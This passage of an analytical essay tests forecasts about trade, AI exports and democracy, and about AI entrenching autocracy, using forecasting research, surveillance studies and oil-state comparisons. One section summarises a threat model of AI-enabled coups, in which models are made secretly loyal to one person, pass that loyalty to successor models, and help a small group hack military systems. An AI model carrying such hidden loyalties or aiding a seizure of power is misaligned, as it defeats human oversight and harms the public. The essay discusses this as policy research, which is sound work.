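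Foxes also learned more from events. Tetlock compared how much experts changed their minds with how much they should have, given what they had said beforehand. Collins reports that foxes made 59 percent of the required change and hedgehogs only 19 percent. In the earlier illustration, China's failure to reach Partly Free by 2015 should have cut confidence in Rowen's number from 50 to 25 percent. At these rates, a typical fox would have cut it to about 35 percent and a typical hedgehog to about 45 percent.

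*Expert Political Judgment*, LeCompte's review of Tetlock's book, describes how experts avoided changing their minds, such as by claiming that the forecast was wrong only about the timing or that an outside shock had interfered. People made both claims about China. Rowen and Chang moved their dates, and Blanchette blamed particular events for the party's change of course. Such an excuse can be true, but forecasters tend to look for one only when they have been wrong.

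Public debate may reward worse forecasters. A New Yorker review of the book, quoted in Reason's *Expert Predictions Often Aren't*, reports that the better known and more often quoted experts were, the less reliable their guesses tended to be. LeCompte adds that hedgehogs predict too much change and that the media favor them. Rowen's forecast of a peaceful transition and Chang's forecast of collapse both made better stories than the actual outcome, in which the party stayed in power for another quarter of a century.

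Tetlock did not test the forecasts about trade and Chinese freedom, and critics think he understates how much experts know compared with ordinary people. His volunteers were also anonymous, so they had less reason to sound certain than a president promoting a bill. We therefore can't conclude from his study that Clinton or Rowen reasoned badly, but it does show that an expert's confidence is weak evidence unless the expert has a record of being right. In 2000, nobody was keeping such records for forecasts about China.

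Sometimes the people who use forecasts do not want them scored. Gardner and Tetlock recall that during the Second World War the statistician Kenneth Arrow found that the army's month-ahead weather forecasts were worthless. His superiors replied that the commanding general knew this but needed them "for planning purposes".

### Five checks

Gardner and Tetlock propose that advocates on both sides of a policy debate state in advance what they expect to happen and what evidence would settle the dispute. The Chinese record suggests five questions that would have exposed the weakness of the 2000 forecasts before anyone knew the outcome. The questions test how much confidence a forecast deserves, but a forecast that passes them can still be wrong.

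1. Does the forecast name a measure and a date? Clinton never said how many internet users would make a critical mass or what a "sea change" would look like, so a loyal supporter could still say that the moment has not come. Rowen named a rating and a year, so anyone can see that he was wrong.

2. Does it have evidence beyond correlation? Rowen relied on the link between wealth and freedom, which Przeworski and Limongi had already shown could arise even if wealth did nothing to end dictatorships.

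3. Does it allow for rulers adapting? People who expected private business to weaken the party did not allow for Jiang Zemin inviting business owners to join it. Kagan had warned three years before the vote that the leaders would look for ways to gain from trade without giving up power.

4. Does it serve the people who spread it? America Online predicted that the internet would reform China while it was lobbying to open the Chinese market. Unions that stood to lose jobs had the opposite interest. When the answer is yes, it makes sense to look for evidence from people with less at stake, as Congress could have done by asking for research on managers or censorship. It does not make the claim false.

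5. Has the forecaster said what would count against it? Clinton counted even censorship of the internet in favor of his forecast. Gilley, by contrast, named signs to watch, so readers could tell by 2022 that his forecast was in trouble, eight years before its final deadline.

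## The claim that exporting AI spreads democracy

Among forecasts about AI, the claim that exporting American AI will spread democracy most resembles the case for PNTR. Its supporters expect countries that build on American chips, data centers and models to absorb democratic values, or at least to depend on the United States and be open to its influence. American officials now promise less political change than Clinton did, and the companies that sell the technology use the boldest language.

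### What officials and companies have promised

Until 2025 Washington mainly restricted AI exports. The Biden administration limited sales of advanced chips to China from 2022, and in January 2025 it proposed worldwide rules. The proposal provoked a backlash from allies, according to CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank. President Trump dropped it and began promoting exports. His executive order of 23 July 2025, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025), created a program in which groups of companies offer foreign buyers a complete package of hardware, data systems, models, security and applications. The government can back the packages it selects with loans, guarantees and political risk insurance.

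The stated aims of Trump's order were worldwide adoption of "American AI technologies, standards, and governance models", closer ties with allies and continued American dominance. The order does not contain the word "democracy". The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* offered the technology to "all countries willing to join America's AI alliance" and warned that failing to meet their demand would send them to America's rivals. The plan calls for approaches to AI governance that "reflect American values", but that passage is about international bodies, not how customers govern themselves.

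The program has grown quickly. In the Commerce Department's *Department of Commerce Begins Inaugural Call for Proposals* (2026), an under secretary hoped that the next generation of AI infrastructure would rest on "American technology, standards, and values". Companies had submitted 78 applications by July, according to the department's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). The department chose the first 33 groups on 16 November, according to Stan's *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (2026). It now calls the program the American SI Exports Program, using the administration's new term for AI, "super intelligence". American diplomats will offer the packages to foreign governments from a "menu". Since 30 November, companies have also been able to apply for help with individual deals.

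OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, went further in May 2025 when it announced OpenAI for Countries, which would help governments build data centers, give their citizens a customized ChatGPT and "spread democratic AI" (OpenAI, 2025). It defined the term by examples, including people's freedom to choose how they use AI, free competition, and "the prevention of government use of AI to amass control". Chris Lehane, who runs the company's global affairs, said the world would have to choose between democratic and autocratic AI, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI* (2025).

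"Democratic AI" could mean AI built in a democracy, AI that respects its users' freedom, or AI that makes the countries using it more democratic. OpenAI's examples concern users' freedom. But the company also set out to build a coalition to promote its "U.S.-built democratic AI", and in a June 2025 paper it contrasted democratic AI with China's "autocratic version" (OpenAI, 2025), so the country of origin seems to matter too. OpenAI never predicted that a particular country would hold freer elections, but many readers will still take the word "spread" as a forecast, just as some of Clinton's audience heard one in 2000.

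Dario Amodei, the head of OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, made a more explicit proposal in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He wanted a coalition of democracies to restrict its adversaries' access to chips and share AI's benefits with other countries in exchange for their help promoting democracy. Amodei noted that free trade had not liberalized China as American policymakers had expected, and he saw no strong reason to think AI would inherently favor democracy.

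Chipmakers promise the least political change from AI exports. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, whose chips train and run most advanced AI, told senators on 3 December 2026 that the United States does best "when the world's AI infrastructure is built on American technology". In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he added that Americans should get the most advanced chips first and in the largest numbers. Together these principles support selling older chips to China, but Huang did not suggest that the sales would change Chinese politics.

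### How exports could lead to political change

AI exports could promote democracy in two ways. Citizens might pick up democratic ideas from the models they use. Or a government might come to depend on American suppliers, and Washington could then demand reforms.

For dependence to lead to reform, a country must adopt American AI, find it hard to replace, face a demand for reform from Washington and give in. Suppose, for illustration, that the chances of these steps, each given the ones before, are 90, 60, 20 and 25 percent. The chance of reform by this route is then 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.25, or about 3 percent. Raising the chance of adoption to 100 percent would add only 0.3 percentage points. Raising the chance that Washington demands reform to 80 percent would lift the total to about 11 percent. An export program mostly raises the chance of adoption, which is already the most likely step.

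### Adoption and dependence

There is good evidence of demand outside China. On 23 November the Commerce Department (2026) agreed to authorize the export of up to 300,000 advanced chips, worth tens of billions of dollars, to Qatar through 2028. Up to 100,000 would go to Qatar's national AI company and the rest to data centers that American companies run there. OpenAI had already chosen the United Arab Emirates (UAE) for its first partnership under OpenAI for Countries.

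These are permissions and plans, so we can't tell from them how many chips buyers will install. We also don't know how many of the sales would have happened without the program. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, argued that the government should use the program to pursue its foreign policy, not merely to approve deals that industry would make regardless. If the buyers would have chosen American technology without help, the program is not the cause of any political effects that technology has.

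The Chinese government has refused much of what Washington agreed to sell. In December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200, a powerful but older chip, to approved Chinese customers, with 25 percent of the proceeds going to the United States. The Commerce Department began reviewing applications case by case in January 2026, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). Washington approved sales to ten companies, including Alibaba and Tencent, but Beijing restricted imports to reduce China's dependence on American technology, even though Chinese companies needed more computing power. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, while several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each, according to a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

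Nvidia said on 17 November that it had stopped these shipments and had no plans for more, without explaining why. The American government had not ruled out more. That week the Treasury secretary said no further limits on older chips were needed, according to ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026).

Beijing's refusal is a problem for any forecast that relies on dependence. Governments that expect a supplier to use their dependence against them have a reason to avoid it, and those with the most to fear from American pressure have the strongest reason. Qatar, which hosts a large American air base, has less to fear.

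### Whether Washington would use its leverage

The United States has power over buyers of its chips. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, a November 2026 rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security, restricted exports to foreign data centers that rent large amounts of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. It also required licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau saw a high risk of diversion. Countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or lose favorable treatment.

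Enforcement is imperfect. Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman and Feldman 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). Still, a seller can have a lot of leverage over a government that wants to buy hundreds of thousands of chips openly, because that many are hard to smuggle.

Whether AI exports promote democracy depends on what Washington asks for in return. When the Commerce Department announced the Qatar deal, it listed requirements on physical security, remote access and customer checks, and mentioned Qatari investment in the United States, but it set out no conditions on elections, the press or surveillance. Freedom House rates both Qatar and the UAE Not Free. The November rule is likewise meant to keep computing power from America's adversaries, and a country can comply with it without becoming freer.

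Washington might add political conditions later, but the Clinton administration's abandoned attempt to tie China's tariff status to human rights suggests this would be hard. Enforcing the conditions would also hurt American AI suppliers. Partner governments in OpenAI's program agree to invest in Stargate, its data center project in the United States, so each side could hurt the other by withdrawing.

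### Whether users absorb democratic values

The other route needs no pressure from Washington. People in an authoritarian country might ask an American chatbot about politics and get a franker answer than their newspapers would give. Chen and Yang's experiment with Beijing students offers some support for this, although few of the students looked for uncensored news without encouragement. People may need less encouragement with chatbots, since they already use them for schoolwork and office work and can ask about politics too.

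A government that buys an AI service can ask for changes to its answers. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* called the partnership part of an initiative "rooted in democratic values". The partner in the UAE is G42, whose chairman is the country's national security adviser and a member of Abu Dhabi's ruling family. Semafor's *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* reported, citing a person who worked on the project, that the UAE hoped the chatbot would project a political line consistent with the monarchy's. Details were still under discussion, and OpenAI planned to keep offering the global version, adapted where Emirati law prohibits certain content.

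OpenAI wrote in *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) that useful AI means "respecting local laws, and reflecting cultural norms and values". This is a reasonable policy for language, schools and medicine, but applying it to politics in a country that punishes criticism of its rulers could leave little difference between democratic and autocratic AI.

Models do carry political views from the places where they are made. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) asked many models to describe prominent and controversial political figures, then measured how favorable the descriptions were. Western and Chinese models favored different figures, and the same model could give different judgments in English and in Chinese. In September 2025 the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also reported censorship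 in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which repeated misleading Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American models tested.

The center works for a government that is competing with China, and its test looked for one country's propaganda, but its finding fits what Chinese law requires of companies that offer chatbots to the public. Both studies measured what models write, and neither tracked whether users' opinions changed. Even if opinions did change, we would have little reason to expect reform, because the party has kept private opinion separate from political organization since 2001.

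### The trade in facial recognition

The best data on AI exports and politics concern surveillance, and they are evidence against the claim that exporting AI spreads democracy. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao, Yang and Yuchtman, 2023) covers 1,636 AI export deals with 136 importing countries between 2008 and 2021. Chinese companies made 201 deals involving facial recognition, more than companies from any other country, and American companies came next with 128.

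Autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than other countries to buy this technology from China. The economists found no such tendency in AI imports from the United States, or in imports of other advanced technologies from China, so a general preference for Chinese goods cannot alone explain the pattern. These governments were especially likely to buy in years of domestic unrest, and the purchases coincided with a decline in the quality of their political institutions.

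This does not prove that the cameras caused the decline. A government facing protests may buy cameras as part of a crackdown that would have weakened its institutions even without them. The data also end before ChatGPT appeared, and chatbots are very different from surveillance cameras.

The study's finding that American exports did not go disproportionately to autocracies might encourage supporters of the claim about American AI, but it doesn't show whether the importing countries became freer. To test that, researchers would have to compare each country before and after it adopted American AI, and with similar countries that did not, as Acemoglu and colleagues did for income. I know of no such study for chatbots or data centers.

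The finding that governments buy AI during unrest is the most useful one for a forecaster, because it suggests that they choose AI for what it can do for them. Forecasts that treat the technology as an outside force acting on the buyer leave this out. The finding doesn't establish whether surveillance AI keeps autocrats in power.

### Who gains from the claim

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter ending 25 October 2026, and stood to gain more if Beijing one day reopened the Chinese market. The American government also has a financial stake, because its 25 percent share of sales on that scale would be about $600 million a quarter.

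Trump changed his policy after months of lobbying by Huang. Official lobbying figures look small beside this kind of access. Nvidia reported spending $640,000 on all federal lobbying in 2024, before the fight over the H200, and OpenAI reported $1.76 million, up from $260,000 in 2023. Both sums are far below what business groups expected to spend on the PNTR bill.

OpenAI gains customers, local money for a start-up fund and foreign investment in its American data centers. Calling the product democratic also gives officials a reason to support the sales. Companies can use appeals to national security in the same way, and senators of both parties have become suspicious of such appeals. In *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix 2026), the Republican chairman warns against putting profit ahead of national security, and Elizabeth Warren,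 the senior Democrat, accuses Huang of having done so for years.

Those who want fewer exports also have interests. Anthropic competes with Chinese AI companies, which would be stronger with more American chips. As with the unions in 2000, this doesn't make its arguments wrong.

### The five checks

The claim that exports will make buyers more democratic does worse on the five checks than the claim that exports will keep buyers from relying on China.

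| Check | Exports will make buyers more democratic | Exports will keep buyers from relying on China |
|---|---|---|
| Names a measure and a date | No | No, though market share would be easy to measure |
| Has evidence beyond correlation | None for American AI | Little, since nobody knows what buyers would have chosen otherwise |
| Allows for rulers adapting | No; the UAE has sought changes to the product | Partly; the November rule anticipates evasion, but Beijing rejected the chips |
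| Serves those who spread it | Yes | Yes |
| Says what would count against it | No | Partly; a move by partners to Chinese suppliers would count as failure |

OpenAI's definition of democratic AI is a better test of its claim that exporting AI spreads democracy than its target of ten projects in the first phase, which measures its business. By that definition, a partnership would have failed if the partner government used OpenAI's technology to identify critics. OpenAI could make the claim much stronger by publishing which uses would lead it to withdraw.

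### The case for exporting anyway

Most of the American government's argument does not depend on political change, so these objections don't affect it. If Qatar runs its hospitals and ministries on American systems, the United States gains revenue and influence whether or not Qatar ever elects its rulers. Someone can reasonably support the exports for these reasons and expect no effect on democracy. *Trump's AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025), from the British think tank Chatham House, criticizes this aim itself, arguing that making allies dependent on American systems offers them little.

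Supporters also argue that if Americans refuse to sell, Chinese companies will sell instead. PNTR's supporters made a similar argument in 2000. The study of facial recognition shows that Chinese companies do supply governments that want surveillance technology. The argument is currently weaker for advanced chips, because Chinese companies are short of computing power themselves.

This argument is also in some tension with the hope for leverage. If a country can easily switch to Chinese suppliers, a threat to cut it off will not achieve much, and if it cannot switch, refusing to sell does not give China the market. Both can be right only if switching is easy before a country builds its systems and hard afterwards. That is plausible for data centers full of Nvidia hardware, but less so for chatbots, since customers can often connect their software to a different model.

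The case for exporting AI is stronger in one respect than the case for trade was in 2000, because American suppliers of hosted AI would have more hold over a government that abused it than Washington had over Beijing after PNTR. With PNTR, the United States gave up its yearly power to withdraw China's low tariffs. It still decides on chip licenses, and a company that hosts a model on its own computers can cut off a customer within minutes. Chips already delivered would keep working for years, however, and nobody can recall a model once users have downloaded it, as they can with many Chinese models. Congress also never used the yearly tariff review to withdraw China's low tariffs, so American suppliers or officials might not use their power over AI either.

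## The claim that AI will entrench autocracy

Many writers on AI make the opposite forecast to Clinton's. They expect AI to strengthen authoritarian rulers, who could use it to watch and censor people cheaply and, eventually, to replace the workers and soldiers they now depend on. China's last 25 years make this forecast look more sensible than Clinton's. But the failure of a forecast about trade is not evidence about AI, so the pessimists' claims need the same testing as his.

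Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, raised the danger in *Machines of Loving Grace*, although EDRM's *Dario Amodei’s Essay on AI, ‘Machines of Loving Grace’* (2024) lists peace and governance among the five subjects that most excited him. He described the danger at length in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). He worries that four uses of AI (autonomous weapons, surveillance, propaganda and strategic advice) "structurally tend to favor autocracies". Today's autocrats need people to carry out their orders, and people often refuse to go beyond a certain point, but machines would not refuse. He thinks a totalitarian state run with AI "may even be the default outcome within China".

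Amodei combines two claims. Researchers have begun to test the one about surveillance, but nobody can yet directly test the one about rulers no longer needing people.

### Facial recognition and protest in China

The best evidence on surveillance comes from an economics paper, *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023). It matched 9,267 news reports of protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020 with a database of almost 3 million government contracts. *AI-tocracy* found about 28,000 contracts between facial-recognition companies and the police or other security agencies. In one, from 2018, a police department in Heilongjiang province bought a system that had to cover at least 30 million people.

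Police bought more of this technology after unrest. When a prefecture (the level of government below a province) had about 18 more events than usual in a quarter, its security agencies signed about 0.7 more contracts in the next quarter, compared with an average of 1.7. Fast-growing cities might have both more protests and more money for police, so the economists also estimated the response using only unrest they could predict from the weather. Thunder or poor visibility affects whether people come out on a day when there is unrest elsewhere in China, but has no obvious connection to police budgets. The response estimated this way was nearly twice as large.

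It was harder to find out whether facial recognition suppressed unrest, because police buy it where they expect trouble. Beraja and colleagues therefore compared how places responded to weather that usually brings unrest. In places with one standard deviation more police facial recognition, the effect of such weather on unrest was about a quarter smaller. Where police had also bought high-resolution cameras, it was smaller by at least half. Cameras alone did not suppress unrest, and facial recognition bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no clear effect.

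The standard error of the estimated one-quarter reduction is half the size of the estimate, so the true reduction could be anywhere from almost nothing to about half. In calendar quarters with average weather, the technology made little difference; the largest of the four estimates is about 0.15 fewer events, against an average of 2.4. Facial recognition seems to have reduced surges of protest more than it reduced protest in general.

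Beraja and colleagues also found that companies with a contract signed after unrest produced about 49 percent more software over the next two years, including software for commercial customers. In this industry, spending on repression funded innovation, whereas Clinton had predicted that economic innovation and political empowerment would "inevitably go hand in hand". Facial recognition is an unusual case, though, because the police have both the money and the data that its developers need.

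The economists do not think China owes its stability mainly to AI, and they say the cycle of repression and innovation is not inevitable, since rulers who seize companies can destroy innovation. The party had kept power for more than sixty years before it had facial recognition. In November 2022, after the period the study covers, crowds in several heavily monitored cities protested against the Covid rules.

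Democracies use AI surveillance too. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), a paper on how AI systems enable authoritarianism, cites British police use of live facial recognition as well as China's surveillance of the Uyghurs. A country can therefore buy the cameras without becoming an autocracy, as long as courts, legislators and journalists can limit how the police use them.

### What AI adds to censorship

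Human censors on Chinese websites usually deleted banned posts within a day, but software can read every post before publication. If each reader passes a message to an average of R new readers, the message will keep spreading unless censors remove more than 1 − 1/R of the copies before anyone reads them. That threshold is a third of the copies when R is 1.5, 80 percent when R is 5, and 95 percent when R is 20. Human censors could remove a third of the copies in time, but probably not 95 percent. AI should therefore help censors most with the messages that spread fastest, which are the ones a government fears during a protest.

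People also adapt to censorship. In 2022, some protesters held up blank sheets of paper, which gave filters no words to match. Newer models can recognize a photograph of a blank sheet and work out what it means, so that trick may not work again, but censors still have to learn of each new trick.

Amodei expects AI to go beyond deleting posts. He imagines software that reads billions of conversations and lists everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who have never said so. Such a list would contain many mistakes. Suppose that in a city of 10 million, one person in a thousand would join an organized opposition, and that the software identifies 95 percent of them but wrongly flags 5 percent of everyone else. It would list 9,500 real opponents and 499,500 other people, so fewer than 2 percent of those listed would be real opponents.

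That would be useless to a court that wanted evidence, but it might suit a ruler who wanted to frighten people or could have software watch all 509,000 at little cost. However, a government that punishes half a million mostly loyal people may turn many of them against it.

### Whether automated control misleads rulers

Farrell, Newman and Wallace argue in *Spirals of Delusion* (2022) that AI could harm autocracies by giving their leaders bad information. Democratic governments learn what people think from elections and a free press. Autocrats lack both, so software that is supposed to measure public opinion without letting the public speak is very attractive to them.

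But the software learns from data that censorship and fear have distorted. People hide their opinions, and officials report what their superiors want to hear. A model trained on this data will tend to confirm what the leaders already believe, and they are the least likely to notice. The three political scientists conclude that AI could seriously undermine autocratic regimes, which may become trapped in their own fantasies.

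This objection works well against the idea that AI will let rulers know what everyone thinks, but it is weaker against the findings on facial recognition, because police can match a face without knowing anyone's honest opinion. AI may well help the police find protesters while leaders still don't know why people protested. Nobody has measured whether leaders who use AI make worse decisions.

Rulers can also survive being badly misinformed. From 1959 to 1961 a famine in China killed tens of millions of people, partly because officials reported harvests that did not exist, and the party stayed in power. The essay's subtitle makes a more defensible claim, that AI "makes dictators more dangerous", since a deluded dictator can be dangerous and still hold power securely.

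### When rulers no longer need their citizens

The other argument for pessimism concerns what rulers get from the people they rule. *Is democracy a fad?* (Garfinkel 2021) starts from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's theory that elites resist democracy because voters may take their wealth. Industrialization weakened this resistance because a factory is harder to divide up than a landed estate, and its owner benefits from public schools that train workers. Industrialization also made it more dangerous to refuse ordinary people's demands, because they could strike, gather in cities and resist conscription into mass armies.

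Garfinkel thinks automation could undo these changes. If machines do nearly all the work, strikes achieve nothing. If machines can also put down protests, elites have less reason to fear them. Elections would become a greater threat to elites, because a large population living on welfare might vote to redistribute much more of the elites' wealth.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that citizens could lose their influence without anyone planning it, because companies and governments that keep people in charge would lose out to competitors that hand decisions to AI. The paper notes that about 60 percent of American national income has gone to workers for over a century. If that share shrinks and governments come to get most of their revenue from taxes on AI profits, they will have little incentive to represent citizens. According to the paper, no one has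 a concrete, plausible plan to prevent this.

This argument is the opposite of modernization theory. Supporters of PNTR thought a growing economy would need educated, independent people, who would then gain political power, while the pessimists about AI think such people will lose power because an automated economy will not need them. *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group*, the description of an 80,000 Hours podcast interview, argues that democracy could flourish because industrial nations needed educated citizens, and that there is "every reason to think" AI with human-level general abilities will reverse the trend.

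In *AI and democracy*, Boix, who defended modernization theory with Stokes in 2003, makes a more limited version of the argument. He thinks AI could draw factories back from poorer countries to rich ones. The poorer countries would then have less of the development and equality that he thinks help democracies last.

The reversed theory has the same weaknesses as the original. Acemoglu and Robinson were among the economists who found that income had no clear effect on democracy after accounting for fixed differences between countries. The simple link between wealth and democracy is therefore not good evidence for the reversed theory, though it makes that theory sound plausible. The finding does not refute Acemoglu and Robinson's own theory, which is about who owns wealth and who can threaten whom.

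China is also a difficult case for the theory. For 25 years the party relied on its citizens' work, taxes and military service without sharing power with them. They mostly lacked the freedom to organize, so their economic importance gave them little say. Automation would therefore take less political power from them than the theory implies, though it could remove their remaining ability to win concessions, such as the end of the Covid rules.

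In democracies, retired people do little paid work and no military service, yet governments spend heavily on their pensions because retirees vote. So people can keep political power after they stop working, at least while elections still decide who governs. Pessimists can reply that retired people are a minority whose rights depend on institutions run by people who work.

Przeworski and Limongi's finding that democracies did not fall in rich countries has two possible explanations. One is that the losers of an election in a rich country still live well and have little reason to risk a coup, in which case the wealth AI creates should make democracies safer. The other is that rich economies depend on millions of skilled people whom no ruler can safely alienate, in which case automation would remove that protection. Incomes and the value of skilled work have risen together almost everywhere,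 so the figures don't show which explanation is right.

### What oil states can tell us

Oil states are an exception, because their governments can become rich without most of their citizens' work. Political scientists call the harm this often does the "resource curse", and some writers on AI now warn of an "intelligence curse". Przeworski and Limongi left the main oil exporters out of their figures, and Rowen made them an exception to his rule. Oil states are the closest evidence we have for what happens when a country's wealth does not depend on its workers.

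*Position* (2026), a paper that proposes a tax on AI use, claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is wrong about Oman. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compared Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both countries earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had had the same autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths per thousand births fell from 159 in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, where the president's circle kept the money, they fell only from 263 to 109. Oil wealth allowed both rulers to govern without elections, but it did not determine how they treated their people.

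Eibl and Hertog think some rulers built welfare states because they feared revolt. A ruler who doesn't need citizens' work may therefore still have to keep them content, unless he is sure he can put down an uprising. So the argument from lost economic leverage depends on the argument about surveillance and automated force, and the evidence for the second argument is a modest reduction in protests when the weather was good for protesting.

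Oil has done much less harm to countries that were already democratic. Norway was a stable democracy with an honest civil service when it found oil, and it now has a public investment fund worth more than $300,000 per citizen. The economists Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti found in 2019 that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those with fairly strong democracies did not. On this evidence, AI wealth would help the Chinese Communist Party stay in power, and would be much less likely to end elections in the United States.

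AI differs from oil in ways that could make this forecast either too strong or too weak. An oil field stays in one place, but companies can copy one another's models and compete until profits shrink, which would leave rulers with less money of their own. On the other hand, oil can only pay soldiers and police, whereas AI might replace them, a situation established democracies have never faced.

### AI-enabled coups

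*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson and two colleagues at Forethought, a research group that studies advanced AI, explains how a few people could take power in a democracy. Even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom can refuse to obey. A leader could avoid this by replacing them with AI systems trained to obey only him. He would not need to automate the whole army, because coups have succeeded with only a few battalions.

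AI systems could also have secret loyalties. Suppose the head of an AI company has replaced his senior engineers with AI and orders it to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to him. Those models could pass the loyalty on to the models they design, and an army could eventually buy robots that run on them. A small group could also keep the most capable AI to itself and use it to hack military systems and plan a takeover. Davidson and his colleagues think each of these dangers increases the others.

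China has already moved slightly in this direction. Beraja and colleagues found that police departments hired fewer officers in the year after buying facial recognition, and a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks. But these departments still depend on people, and nobody has yet carried out the kind of coup that Forethought describes.

In April 2025 the group wrote that such a coup would require AI far more capable than the systems of the time. AI has since become much better at hacking, one of the abilities on the group's list. In a 2026 post about AI policy, Amodei wrote that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, had "scrambled the global cybersecurity landscape".

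These arguments also complicate the claim that AI will entrench autocracy. Forethought points out that people could use AI to seize power from a dictator as well as from an elected government. An autocrat who replaces his generals with machines would have to trust whoever builds and updates them. AI could make autocracy last longer as a form of government while putting each autocrat in more danger. Rulers who understand this may automate their armies slowly.

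### The case for hope

Some writers think AI could strengthen democracies that act in time. According to Democracy Digest's *The New Fire*, Ben Buchanan and a colleague, who wrote a book of that name, call it "too fatalistic" to think that AI will help autocracies at democracies' expense. Plurality's *A Widening Gulf* argues that technology and democracy are in conflict because of the paths both have taken, which implies that people could choose better ones.

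Garfinkel offers two reasons for hope. If automation makes everyone much richer, elites lose less by sharing, since half of an enormous fortune is nearly as good as all of it. Automation could also protect vote counting and law enforcement from interference, though he notes that a dictatorship could use the same tools to protect itself.

Amodei wants democracies to stop selling advanced chips and chip-making tools to China, to use AI in their own defense, and to ban domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda. He says the American government could probably record every conversation held in a public place without breaking the Constitution, and that AI could turn the recordings into a map of citizens' loyalties. Legislators could prevent this by passing new laws now, before anyone has built such a system.

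Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from several suppliers and that no one person control enough of it to stage a coup. Its researchers think countermeasures could reduce the risk to very low levels if work starts immediately. This plan is in some tension with Amodei's, because he wants the United States and its allies to dominate powerful AI, and Forethought warns that a coup becomes easier as fewer people control the best systems. Amodei acknowledges this kind of conflict and lists AI companies, including by implication his own, among those he worries about.

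The hopeful forecasts are that democracies can protect themselves if they act. That condition is demanding, and the forecasts don't include a prediction that democracies will meet it.

### The five checks

Few pessimistic forecasts name a measure and a date, but Garfinkel's does. He first gave an 80 percent chance that a substantially smaller share of people will live in democracies a thousand years from now than today, provided that people still exist and govern themselves. After readers objected, he publicly lowered the figure to 65 percent and called it mostly made up. The forecast is of little practical use because nobody alive can score it, but he stated it clearly enough for readers to dispute.

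Writers on the intelligence curse suggest watching where governments get their money. In the rich countries of the OECD, corporate taxes supplied an average of 11.5 percent of government revenue in 2022, while oil supplies about 75 percent of Saudi Arabia's. A large shift towards taxes on AI companies would be a sign that rulers were coming to depend less on citizens, but it would not show that citizens had lost any rights.

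The evidence that facial recognition helps Chinese police limit protest goes beyond correlation. The evidence for the claim about lost economic leverage is a comparison with oil states, most of which were undemocratic before they had oil.

The pessimists allow for rulers adapting, which is the main thing the optimists of 2000 left out, but they are more likely to overlook how other people adapt. Protesters change their methods, voters can demand restrictions, and officials may refuse to install systems that will replace them.

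Some pessimists stand to benefit from their warnings. Anthropic, for example, would gain from a ban on selling chips to its Chinese competitors. Critics accuse the company of stoking fear to limit competition, according to The Decoder, and others point to its $200 million contract with the Pentagon. But Amodei's warning about AI companies does not serve Anthropic in any obvious way, and *AI-tocracy* came from academic economists who were not selling a product.

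The hardest part of testing this forecast is saying what would count against it. If China remains an autocracy, that will be very weak evidence for the forecast, because China would probably have remained one anyway. At Przeworski and Limongi's average rate of transition, a dictatorship has an 81 percent chance of lasting another ten years. If AI halved the yearly risk of a transition, the chance would be 90 percent. Suppose we now think it equally likely that AI halves the risk and that it has no effect. If China is still an autocracy at the end of 2036, our confidence that AI had entrenched it should rise only from 50 to about 53 percent.

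Looking at many countries together would be a better test. Among 90 autocracies, we would expect about 17 transitions in ten years at the old rate and about 9 at the halved rate. Researchers would still have to check whether the rate fell more in the autocracies that used the most AI, since something else could have lowered it everywhere.

### Where pessimists repeat the old mistake

Some pessimists describe the future as confidently as Clinton did, while others state what their forecast depends on. The title of Harari's *Why Technology Favors Tyranny* (2018) is unconditional, but the text says that AI will concentrate power among a small elite "if we don’t take steps to stop it". Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, calls the destruction of democratic institutions a tail risk (an unlikely but very harmful outcome) and thinks AI might instead bring unprecedented freedom.

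| Source | Claim | Stated condition |
|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours | AI will reverse the trend that let democracy flourish | AI reaches human-level general abilities |
| *Position* | Governments will lose their incentive to look after citizens | AI replaces workers as the main source of revenue |
| Harari | AI will concentrate power in a small elite | Nobody takes steps to stop it |
| Kulveit and colleagues | People could lose influence over governments for good | AI replaces people in most roles |
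| Forethought | A small group could seize power, even in a democracy | AI far beyond that of 2025, and no countermeasures |
| Carvalho | AI breaks democratic institutions | An unlikely outcome |

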